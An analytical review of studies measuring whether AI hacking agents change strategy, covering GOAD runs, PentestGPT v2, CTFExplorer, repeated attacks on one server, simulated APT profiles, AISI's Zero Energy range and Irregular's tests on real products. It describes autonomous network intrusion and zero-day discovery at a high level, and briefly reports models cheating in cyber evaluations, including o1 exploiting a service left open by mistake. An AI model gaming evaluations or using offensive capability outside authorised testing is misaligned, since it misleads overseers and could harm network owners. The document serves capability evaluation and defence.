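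Even this doesn't demonstrate strategic flexibility. The researchers scored the agent on the number of accounts it took over, so a second approach could add an account without replacing a failed way to reach the first. An agent working through a preset list of approaches would produce the same record as one that changed plan because an approach had failed. The study also left open whether a model could gain full control of the network, so it doesn't show two complete routes to that goal.

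Happe and Cito's paper shows how an agent can fail to switch plans. They use "rabbit hole" to mean that the planner gave the executor the same task for an extended period, for example more than five times in a row. This happened at least once in every run of the o1 configuration. At the end of a run, the agent had an average of 6.5 leads it had noted but not followed up. More planning didn't obviously help. The two runs with the most planning rounds, 61 and 66, compromised one account each, while a run with 36 rounds compromised three.

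According to the summary of Happe and Cito, the planners added several advanced attacks to their task trees but never selected them. A tester who counted strategies from the trees would have credited the agents with all of these attacks.

An apparent change of plan could also come from memory, because GOAD and written solutions to it are public and may have been in the model's training data. Happe and Cito looked for attacks that skipped a necessary step, such as using a correct password that the agent had not yet discovered, and found none. That rules out the crudest kind of copying, but a model could still have learned from a published solution which weakness to try first and which to try next. A better check would be to alter the network so that the familiar order no longer works.

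### Why agents stay too long

Deng and colleagues looked for the causes in a larger set of failures. They tested five openly available agent systems, Cochise among them, on 104 web tasks, 13 practice machines and GOAD. Two researchers then read the records of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each system, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
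| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Committed too early to one path | 16% |
| Kept exploring and never attacked | 12% |
| Completed single steps but couldn't join them | 12% |

The first two causes are gaps in capability. The agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out, so better tools or instructions should help. In the remaining 58%, the agent had already shown it could use its tools, but it failed to stay on a path toward the goal.

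An agent that commits too early goes down the rabbit hole again, working deeper into one path without having looked around and missing an easier one. An agent that never stops exploring makes the opposite mistake, collecting information about several weaknesses without using any of them. This resembles the underthinking seen in mathematics, except that these agents may never have started on any attack. Together the two mistakes account for 28% of the failures. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often an agent changed strategy and succeeded.

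These problems matter more in longer attacks. On the web tasks, which typically take one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of failures. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of the tools used.

Deng and colleagues attribute the second group of failures to a single cause, the agent's inability to judge difficulty during the attack. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or thirty has no good basis for leaving it, which plausibly explains the rabbit holes. The explanation fits less well when an agent forgets a password it found an hour earlier, although the researchers argue that such an agent has failed to track how full its context (the text the model can consider at one time) has become.

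Older models often didn't manage a proper retry, let alone a new strategy. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, along with three systems that divide the work between several modules. The agents often repeated commands they had already completed, or attempted a subtask again, apparently without taking account of the first result. Some kept producing malformed commands even after corrective feedback.

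All six agents failed every task that required them to intercept traffic between two other computers. They tried interception methods that the network's configuration ruled out, and didn't recognise that these couldn't work. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' difficulty with live, fast-changing networks, which probably explains more of them than poor planning does.

Across the seven kinds of task, the researchers also recorded 23 human interventions for GPT-4, 49 for a system called AutoAttacker and 5 for one called PenHeal, so some changes of approach may have been a person's idea. PenHeal also got stuck in loops least. Huang and colleagues credit this to its persistent plan and to prompts containing what-if questions, which means the harness prompted the model to change approach.

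### Switches built into the harness

If agents stay too long because they misjudge difficulty, a harness could estimate the difficulty for them. Deng and colleagues built one, PentestGPT v2, which arranges the possible attacks as a tree and assesses each branch on four things:

- how many steps probably remain
- how strong the evidence is that the weakness exists
- how much of the model's context the branch is using up
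- how often attempts of this kind have succeeded so far

A search procedure uses the assessment to decide whether to explore a branch further, attack or abandon it. On a network with a website flaw and an open backup, several failed attacks on the website would lower its success record, and the backup would start to look better if the evidence for it was good and few steps remained. The agent would then switch to the backup, even if the model would have kept attacking the website without the search procedure.

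According to Deng and colleagues, adding the difficulty assessment to agents reduced the rate of the second group of failures from 58% to 27%, while the rate of the first group stayed the same. Both new rates are most likely percentages of the original failures, since percentages of the remaining failures would add up to 100%. On that reading, 31 of every 100 original failures no longer occurred. That is slightly more than the 28 in which the agent committed too early or never stopped exploring, so the assessment must also have prevented some other failures, unless the categories overlap.

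The complete PentestGPT v2 system compromised four of the five GOAD machines, compared with two at most for the older systems. It also completed up to 91% of the web tasks, compared with 61% for the best older system. Not all of this improvement comes from better decisions about when to leave a path, because PentestGPT v2 also has 38 specially prepared security tools and a separate memory for its findings. Removing components one at a time showed that the tools mattered most for short tasks, and planning and memory for long ones.

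Better planning tools seem to help, but a substantial part of the problem remains. With these tools, the test also measures the model and its tools together, not the model alone. When PentestGPT v2 abandons one weakness and succeeds through another, the system has changed strategy, and the danger to a defender is the same whether the model or the search procedure made the decision. But the model may only have carried out the new instruction. To credit the model with the switch, a tester would have to see it change strategy without the search procedure.

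In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) tried to observe such choices more directly. They put 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and didn't tell the agent which services were there or what their vulnerabilities were. The agent had to find the services, decide which to pursue and give up on those where it made no progress. Each service had its own hidden string.

In the agent that the researchers supplied, however, the harness makes many of these choices. After a first scan, it puts every service in a queue and assigns each one to a team of agents. An agent may attack only the service it receives. Within that service, the harness also decides when to reconsider:

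1. Each agent reviews its own work after using 50% and 80% of its budget. If the review is favourable, it can ask for more budget, up to four times.
2. When an agent finishes without success, a supervising model summarises what it tried and writes new instructions for the next agent.
3. After three agents have failed, another model, the critic, can step in and tell the agent to change direction.
4. If a set number of attempts have turned up nothing of at least medium severity, the harness declares the service a dead end.

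The harness thus determines when the plan changes, and a model usually decides how. This steers the agent less strongly than the pruning in PentestGPT v2, but it still makes it hard to say what the attacking agent would have done without a prompt to stop and think.

With these rules in place, Gemini 3 Pro recovered the most strings, 11 out of 40. DeepSeek V4 Pro recovered 8, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 7 each, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3.5 recovered 5 each. Four models got through all 40 services within the budget, while Opus 4.5 got through 31 and Sonnet 4 got through 29. Rani and colleagues see a gap between exploring widely and exploiting what is found. The totals support that, but they don't show whether a model abandoned a service too early or couldn't exploit the flaw.

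The newer models at least didn't repeat themselves much. For five of the six, repeated observations made up less than 5% of the total. Huang and colleagues' study measured repeated commands instead, so this is only weak evidence of progress.

An agent would change strategy if it dropped one suspected weakness in a service and recovered the string through another weakness in the same service. Moving to the next service doesn't count, because each service is a separate objective. In Rani and colleagues' evaluation system, agents label each finding, for example as an observation, an untested hypothesis or a working exploit, and in one mode they are also asked which earlier finding led to it. A reader could use these records to trace where one line of attack ended and another began, but the main results count recovered strings and not changes of strategy.

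The evaluation also compares the agent's work with a written solution, stage by stage. This can penalise an agent that finds a different route, as can the subtask scores in the Pentest-R1 study.

### Newer models

Upgrading the model clearly helped in Deng and colleagues' tests, though it left most of GOAD uncompromised. With GPT-4o, four of the five older systems took over no GOAD machines and Cochise took over one. With GPT-5, those four took over one each and Cochise took over two. On the web tasks, the weakest system with GPT-5 did slightly better than the strongest with GPT-4o, 40% against 39%. These results leave room to doubt the paper's argument that more capable models alone won't remove the planning problem.

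The best models of 2026 get much further. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests on a similar network, where the goal was to control the whole domain, the group of accounts and computers under one administration. Claude Mythos started with a stolen employee login and gained administrator control on every attempt, finding its own route to higher privileges rather than following a script. Three other models also took full control of the domain.

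This is strong evidence that current models can plan and finish an attack that the 2025 agents left incomplete. It is weaker evidence that they switch strategies when one fails, because a model that always succeeds may never have to abandon a strategy, and a route the model devised itself may have been the first one it tried.

In the harder version of the test, the testers withheld the stolen login. Mythos still broke in from outside and took over the domain, while every other model failed. Withholding the login works much like a route-closure test, because it rules out any strategy that began with the login. Mythos could evidently reach the objective through at least two different entrances. The later steps may have been the same in both attacks, in which case a single repair further inside the network could stop both. Mythos never had the login in the harder test, so it didn't have to notice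 that an approach had failed and give it up.

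## Do repeated runs against the same target take different routes?

If testers don't see an agent switch strategies during a run, they can still run the same task many times and compare the routes it takes. How much variety they find depends heavily on what they count as a route.

### Measures of variety

Suppose a tester makes N runs and sorts them by route. There are four usual ways to put a number on the variety:

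- The diversity ratio is the number of distinct routes divided by N.
- Shannon entropy also takes account of how often each route appears. A route that makes up a share p of the runs contributes −p ln p, and the entropy H is the sum of these contributions. It is zero if every run takes the same route.
- The effective number of routes, exp(H), turns the entropy back into a count. A value of 2 means as much variety as two equally common routes.
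- The Good–Turing estimate is the number of routes that appeared exactly once, divided by N. It estimates the probability that the next run will take a route the tester hasn't seen.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the last of these while breaking codes at Bletchley Park. It estimates the chance that the next run will take a new route as the share of the N runs whose route appears in no other run. This is a reasonable guess because each of those runs would have shown a new route to someone who had seen only the others.

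On the small example network, where routes A and B share the service account and route C uses the open backup, ten runs might come out like this:

| Routes taken in ten runs | Diversity ratio | Entropy H | Effective number exp(H) | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5, C 5 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A 9, C 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| A 4, B 3, C 3 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 0 |
| C 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

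An agent that splits its runs evenly between A and C has the same diversity ratio as one that takes A nine times out of ten and C otherwise, but their effective numbers differ. The diversity ratio also falls as the number of runs grows, even if the agent's behavior stays the same. An agent that alternates between A and C scores 0.2 after ten runs and 0.02 after a hundred. A Good–Turing estimate of zero doesn't prove that the tester has seen every route. If an agent takes a route 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will miss it.

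All four numbers depend on how the tester sorts runs into strategies. Under the cautious rule, A and B count as one strategy, so the effective number for the agent that used all three routes drops from 3.0 to 1.8, slightly below that of the agent that split its runs between A and C. The measures also don't reflect whether the runs succeeded.

### How finely to describe a run

Outside security, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models do each of 19 office tasks ten times. One task was to find an email and schedule a meeting with its sender. The agents' final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases. The details they gave their tools, such as search terms and dates, had an average similarity of 0.69, where 1 means identical. The order in which they used the tools had an average similarity of 0.87. A tester could therefore call these agents highly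 variable or fairly predictable, depending on which of these measures they used.

Yagubyan compared the tool orders of two runs at a time. The similarity score is 1 minus the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If one run takes five steps and another takes the same five plus an extra one, their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Counting distinct sequences would show only that the two runs differ, not how much they overlap.

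When a model's runs on a task used tools in very similar orders, 90% of the results were correct, compared with 61% when the orders were less alike. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool. Variation in the details had no clear link to success. Even so, these results give reason not to treat variety as a skill.

### Four hundred attacks on one server

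*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) is the largest study of repeated attacks. It ran each of four models 100 times with the same prompt, harness and target design. Earlier studies typically ran each model between one and ten times, according to a survey it cites. None of the four is among today's leading models, and GPT-4o-mini and qwen2.5-coder aren't reasoning models.

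The target was a server with three planted weaknesses: a flaw in a website's database, a weak password on a remote-login service, and a file server that let anyone read a confidential file. The agent had up to 25 steps to exploit all three services. At each step, the model gave a command and a label for the current phase, such as reconnaissance or an attack on the website. Erdem counts every distinct sequence of these labels as a strategy.

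| Model | Distinct phase sequences | Usual first target | Average steps | Runs that exploited all three services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | file server (82 runs) | 24 | 56 |
| qwen2.5-coder | 69 | file server (63 runs) | 12 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | website (90 runs) | 16 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | website (67 runs) | 11 | 61 |

Every fully successful run used the same three weaknesses, because the objective was to exploit all three services. The sequences differ mainly in the order of the attacks and the number of steps spent on each. Erdem concludes that GPT-4o-mini explores the target most broadly and would suit a red team that wants to find as many attack paths as possible, but fixing the website would have blocked full success in every run of every model.

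Order can still matter to a defender trying to detect an attack in progress. If almost every attack has its own sequence, software that looks for a known sequence will miss most of them. Erdem suggests watching instead for the change from scanning to active attack, which happens whatever the order. This is sensible, but it concerns how an attack looks from outside and doesn't show whether the attacker has another way in.

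The harness also caused some phase changes. If a model gave the same attack label three times in a row, the harness instructed it to move on to the next phase. The prompt listed the phases in a fixed order, with the website first and the file server last. Claude and Gemini usually started with the website, while GPT-4o-mini and qwen2.5-coder usually went straight to the file server. A model may therefore have produced few sequences partly because it followed instructions.

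Longer runs also have more chances to diverge. If an agent had a 10% chance of departing from its usual sequence at each step, a 12-step run would match that sequence 28% of the time and a 24-step run only 8% of the time, even though the agent would be no more inventive in the longer run.

Erdem checked whether the step limit had inflated GPT-4o-mini's figure by looking only at its 56 successful runs. All 56 had different sequences, which Erdem takes as evidence that the diversity is genuine. But 49 of those runs had also continued to the step limit, so the check doesn't remove the effect of run length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because qwen2.5-coder had shorter runs than Gemini but more distinct sequences. However, many of qwen2.5-coder's runs stopped too soon (36 after exploiting two services and 18 after one), and stopping at different points creates new sequences without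 a new approach.

Claude's figure is the hardest to interpret. Erdem meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token), but the calls to Claude used the default of 1.0 by mistake. That should have made Claude's runs more varied. Meanwhile, overload errors at Anthropic's service cut short 39 of the 100 runs, which pushed the figure the other way. (An earlier draft of the paper had taken these errors for refusals by the model.)

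The errors dominated 32 of those runs, most of which stopped after about three steps and looked the same. These 32 runs account for at least one of Claude's 28 sequences, so the other 68 produced at most 27. Leaving out the 32 could raise the diversity ratio from 0.28 to as much as 0.40. Erdem excludes Claude from the paper's comparison of variety because of both problems.

### What the 98 sequences count

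Erdem writes that only two of GPT-4o-mini's runs share a phase sequence, but that would leave 99 distinct sequences, and the paper reports 98. To get 98, either two pairs of runs must match or three runs must have the same sequence. Then 96 or 97 sequences, respectively, appeared exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate is 0.96 or 0.97.

The categories are too fine for counting strategies. If each distinct sequence were a strategy, the next attack would almost certainly use one not seen in the previous hundred, which isn't believable on a server with three planted weaknesses. An attacker can start on three services in only six different orders, or 16 if we also count attacks that stop after two services, one or none. The rest of the variety has to come from extra steps, returns to an earlier service, and labels that don't refer to a service at all.

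The same 100 runs look much less varied when they are grouped by coarser categories. The effective number of groups is about 97 when the runs are grouped by phase sequence. When they are grouped by the first service attacked, 82 fall into one group, and the effective number is between 1.6 and 1.8 if the other 18 went to the remaining two services. All 56 successful runs exploited the same set of services.

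The models rank differently again by how varied their commands are. Erdem reports a command entropy of 5.92 for GPT-4o-mini, 5.16 for qwen2.5-coder, 5.13 for Claude and 4.57 for Gemini. These values appear to be in bits, because the paper also gives an entropy of 4.84 for a single step, and a single step over a hundred runs can't exceed ln 100 = 4.61 in natural units. Raising 2 to each power gives effective numbers of about 61, 36, 35 and 24 commands. Claude and qwen2.5-coder used about equally varied commands, although one had 28 phase sequences and the other 69.

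For the other models, the published totals don't determine the Good–Turing estimate. Out of qwen2.5-coder's 69 sequences, anywhere from 38 to 68 could have appeared once, which puts the estimate between 0.38 and 0.68. For Gemini it could be anything from 0 to 0.47. A tester deciding whether more runs are worth the money needs that number, and the diversity ratio alone doesn't supply it. (Erdem has released the logs, so others can work it out.)

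Good–Turing also assumes that the runs are independent. These runs were not fully independent, because a scanning tool kept its results between runs, and 398 of the 400 runs could use results from an earlier one. Erdem estimates that this saved between 5 and 30 seconds per run and didn't change the number of steps. Shared results should make runs more alike if they have any effect, so they don't explain the 98 sequences.

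The study does contain one difference that would matter to a defender. An agent could get into the remote-login service by guessing the weak password or by trying login details it had read in the confidential file. As in the attacks on GOAD, these approaches rely on different weaknesses, so they are distinct strategies for this one service. Nothing in the prompt suggested trying the login details from the file, but GPT-4o-mini did so in 49 runs and qwen2.5-coder in 57, while Claude and Gemini never did.

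Claude and Gemini may still have been able to reuse the login details. They attacked the remote login before they had seen the file, and once they had guessed a password they didn't need another. Memory may also have mattered, since the harness kept the full history for qwen2.5-coder but only about the last five exchanges for the other three. GPT-4o-mini reused the login details despite its short memory, which suggests that attacking the file server early mattered more.

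### When runs converge

Gemini had the most full successes and used about half as many phase sequences as GPT-4o-mini. A comparison of four models is weak evidence, but a much larger study of question answering found a similar pattern. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) gave four models 200 questions that required facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times per model. The models averaged between 2.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 4.2 (Llama 3.1 70B) distinct action sequences per question. When a model used one or two sequences on a question, 82–87% of its answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 41–65% when it used four or more.

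Much of that gap exists because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. Among the easy questions alone, it shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. Some variety does seem to be a sign that the agent is unsure what to do. But agents were also consistently wrong on 5.5–10% of the questions. Mehta explains that an early mistake can commit an agent to a bad path, and that the agent often repeats the mistake when run again. An attacking agent that always begins with a hopeless approach would look just as consistent as one that always finds the open backup.

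Variety also depends on how many good options the task offers. In Yagubyan's office tasks, tool orders were less similar for vague requests with several valid solutions (a similarity of 0.79) than for the others (0.89). If one route through a network is much easier than the rest, a competent attacker should keep taking it.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and well-funded hacking group, often working for a state. The researchers wrote prompts that told Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five such groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. If instructions can make a model attack in different ways, these prompts should have done it.

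The agents attacked two cyber ranges. One simulated a company with about 20 machines, and the other, which the researchers call the military range, simulated a hospital and a government agency behind separate firewalls. A second AI agent, either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model called alias2-mini, defended the range and had 30 minutes to prepare. The researchers ran each combination of five profiles, two ranges and two defenders once, for a total of 20 experiments. Without exact repeats, we can't tell whether a difference between two profiles came from the prompt or from chance.

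By the researchers' count, the attacker won all ten experiments on the enterprise range and none of the ten on the military range. Some results are less clear. One enterprise win involved only two machines, both firewalls, which is below the paper's threshold of three machines or control of the whole domain. On the military range, one experiment ended in a draw, and in another the attacker broke into two machines after the defender's session had finished.

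In eight of the ten enterprise wins, the attacker took over the same defensive tool, a program that security staff use to inspect and manage all the machines on the network. The tool still had a preset login, which let the attacker send commands to other machines through a channel that looked like ordinary administration. None of the five profiles described this behaviour, and the agents were supposed to be imitating groups with very different habits.

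This was a good choice for an attacker because one unchanged login gave access to many machines, with less risk of detection than attacking each one separately. The agents also had other reasons to converge, since they all ran on the same model with the same tools and shared a base prompt with instructions to try quick and quiet methods before noisy ones. The profiles did lead to some differences later in the attacks, such as in how the agents stole further passwords. These were mostly differences of technique, so a defender couldn't assume that each of the five profiles would produce a different strategy.

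The paper declares no competing interests, but seven of its eleven authors work at Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini and the harness, and another works at the company that provided the ranges. These ties call for particular caution about the claim that alias2-mini matched Opus 4.6 strategically as a defender, because alias2-mini lost an average of 9.8 machines per experiment on the enterprise range, compared with 4.6 for Opus. The takeover of the defensive tool is a simpler finding and easier to check against the logs, although a language model drafted the report on each experiment before a person reviewed it.

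On the military range, the attackers' convergence looked less competent. Balassone and colleagues report that they ran out of workable paths and fell into repetitive scanning well before their time was up. By then, some had tried more than one kind of weakness. One sent phishing emails and got no response, another found working email logins but couldn't get past a firewall, and a third used an exposed service to map about 40 machines but couldn't break into them. In earlier work with no defender present, an AI attacker took over the same range in about 48 hours, compared with about 4 hours for the enterprise range. The military range therefore had at least one complete route before the defender changed anything, but it is unknown whether one remained open during these experiments, which gave the attacker about five and a half hours.

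The enterprise range gives limited evidence of what happens when a defender removes the easy options. In two experiments, Opus 4.6 as the defender changed the domain's passwords before the attack began, and the attacker took over three machines in one and two in the other. In the other three experiments with Opus as the defender, the attacker took over four to eight. Changing the passwords may have left the attacker with no good alternative, or the attacker may have failed to find one. The experiments used different profiles and each ran only once, so luck could also explain the gap. A route-closure test would be needed to tell whether an attacker repeats a route out of habit or because it is a good choice.

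## What do models do when no route has been planted?

Designers of cyber ranges usually plant a complete route, so they know one exists, and an agent that succeeds has followed it. Success on a network without a planted route means the agent found a way in that the designers missed. That is harder and closer to a real attack, but a defender can't tell from one such discovery whether the agent could make another.

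### Scoring a planted chain

The AI Security Institute built its earlier ranges from vulnerabilities "arranged into sequential attack chains". The Last Ones, a 32-step range, has about 20 machines in four sections of a network. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of its ten attempts.

The AI Security Institute counts the steps each model completed as well as the complete attacks. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 16. If each of Mythos Preview's three complete runs covered all 32 steps, its seven failed runs averaged about 18. Counting steps lets testers measure partial progress along a planted chain, but they can't do this when nobody knows the route in advance.

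Step counts work badly for an agent that leaves the chain. Suppose an agent completes the first 10 steps, finds an administrator's password in a forgotten file, and goes straight to the last step. Counting only the steps it carried out would give it 11 out of 32, fewer than Mythos Preview's average failed run. Counting every step up to the furthest point it reached would give it 32, the same as a run that followed the whole chain. The first method penalises the alternative route and the second hides it, so a tester would have to read the transcript to find it.

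Testers may also disagree about whether to allow such a run. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An unplanned route can be hard to tell from a cheat. For example, when o1 used a management service that its testers had left open by mistake, it did what a real attacker would do, but it also avoided the task the testers had set.

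A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. It also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If the successful runs on The Last Ones followed the planted chain, the rise from three completions there to six means the model became more reliable at one strategy or had better luck, not that it gained another strategy.

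### A hardened network without a planted route

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a range with stronger defences and no planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, the reviewers found no complete route to the objective. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

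The network has separate groups of accounts and computers for corporate work, management and research. Administrators do their privileged work on a dedicated machine, the systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and the computers run security software. The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the testers gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows systems and prove it by recovering a scrambled copy of an administrator's password.

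The institute tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | never solved | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and headlines focused on those figures. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also gives the medians, which describe a typical run better. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers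 would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are easier to interpret because the other models' success shows that the unplanted range had at least one complete route. Sol didn't complete one within the limits of the test, but the institute cautions that it might with more time, more computing power or a different configuration, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). The result therefore doesn't establish that Sol lacks the ability altogether.

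### Hypotheses and experiments

According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, both Astra models attacked the hardened services in a similar way: they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

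The attacks on Zero Energy are better evidence of planning than the attacks on GOAD, because GOAD has published solutions and nobody had used Zero Energy before. The models must have known a great deal about Windows networks in general, but they can't have memorised a solution to Zero Energy.

The institute's description is weaker evidence that they changed strategy. Over 15 hours, some of the agent's hypotheses were presumably wrong, and it very likely dropped some ideas and tried others. But a hypothesis can be as small as whether a service will accept a certain kind of message, or as large as whether the research systems have a second entrance. An agent that tests twenty small ideas about one service is still working on one weakness. The description would fit that agent as well as it would fit one that gave up on the service and attacked something else.

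### One route or many?

The range also had an entrance that the institute's review had missed, according to Diario TI. An error in the router's configuration let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. According to the institute, as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the models therefore started as if the network had already been compromised, though they still had no login.

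A defender would want to know whether all 23 successful runs depended on this error. Neither Help Net Security nor Thesis9 reports how many runs used it, or whether the runs took the same route afterwards. The institute's own announcement refers to "attack paths" in the plural. That could mean several complete routes, one for each model, or several stretches of a single route. At least three accounts of what happened are consistent with these results:

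| What the successful runs may have done | Distinct strategies | Effect of repairing the router |
|---|---|---|
| All used the router error and then the same weaknesses | 1 | stops every route |
| All used the router error and then different weaknesses | 1 | stops every route |
| Some used the router error, others broke in through the outer machines, and the two groups had no weakness in common | 2 | leaves one strategy open |

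In all three cases, the success rate and pass@k for any number of runs are 100%. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably get into this network as the institute configured it, but they don't show that it has several strategies for doing so. The phrase "assumed compromise" suggests that the extra access mattered, which makes the first two cases more likely than the third, but an agent can have access to an internal service without needing it.

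The running times don't show whether the runs took different routes either. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of its median time. The model may have found a shorter route in that run, or taken the usual one with fewer wrong guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Astra has the same two possible explanations.

The runs might also have converged because of how the simulation was built. The designers had tried to remove every complete route, so perhaps only one remained. If so, even a highly flexible agent would have taken it every time, and Zero Energy couldn't distinguish that agent from one with a single idea. Several routes could also have shared accidental weaknesses. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the institute had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for logins held in a computer's memory, because they didn't work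 well in the simulation. If every route relied on the same one of these gaps, fixing it could close them all, even with the router error still in place.

The institute plans to correct the router error, isolate parts of the network more strictly, and test starting positions outside and inside the network. A success from outside would show that the Astra models can get in without the error. A failure would be harder to explain, because the new version changes several things at once and the models might have lost a route that never depended on the router.

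### What the range leaves out

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public versions will do. An attacker using the public versions would first have to get around OpenAI's refusals and monitoring.

Zero Energy also had automatic security software but no human or AI defenders. This matters more for strategic flexibility than the other omissions. An agent could spend 15 or 40 hours on experiments without anyone noticing the failed ones. On a defended network, a failed experiment may raise an alarm, and defenders may close the route the agent is using. The models here never had to find a new route for that reason.

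Thesis9 notes that the network's small size gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. It has no cloud services, no forgotten old systems, and no real employees who might be tricked into giving up a password. A real company probably allows more distinct strategies than Zero Energy did, so an agent with only one good idea would find more places to use it, and an agent with several would have more chances to switch.

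Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. He also thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Both statements can be true because many companies are less secure than Zero Energy. The institute describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

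### Attacks on real products

A simulated network always contains some of its designers' choices, even when they plant no route. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, avoids part of this problem by using real software and hardware in its FrontierCyber tests. Each challenge sets an objective that can be checked, with no planted flaw and no predefined way to reach it. Depending on the challenge, the agent may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the company carried out with OpenAI, gives these success rates:

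| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Sol's rates rise slightly from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. If the predictions of difficulty were good, the rates should fall as the level rises. Someone who picks a real product, rather than planting a flaw, has to guess what an attacker will need to find. The models may have found easier ways into some Hard targets than the designers had foreseen. They may also be good at different things from the human experts whose judgement the predictions reflect. Irregular doesn't give the number of challenges at each level, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

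GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws the product's makers don't yet know about. One was in a widely used database system and let an attacker run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages also change or delete them. To find it, the model took apart the relevant system components, tested its idea on its own message databases, and checked that the attack worked before touching the target message. This process resembles the hypotheses and experiments on Zero Energy.

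A third flaw gave the model control of one part of a browser. Irregular had turned off the barrier that normally confines a web page's code, so an attacker would need a second flaw to get through that barrier in an ordinary browser. In attack-tree terms, the model had satisfied one of the two conditions of an AND node.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, reaching each objective in at least one way. This shows that it can find flaws in many kinds of product. A defender of the database would want to know whether the model could find a second flaw in it after the makers had repaired the first. Irregular doesn't report rerunning the challenges after repairs, but it is disclosing the flaws to the makers. Once the makers have fixed them, repeating the same challenges would be a route-closure test on real software.

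Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes closer to testing whether agents change their plans. Its ten long scenarios require an agent to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. An agent could recover by repairing a command or by changing strategy, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

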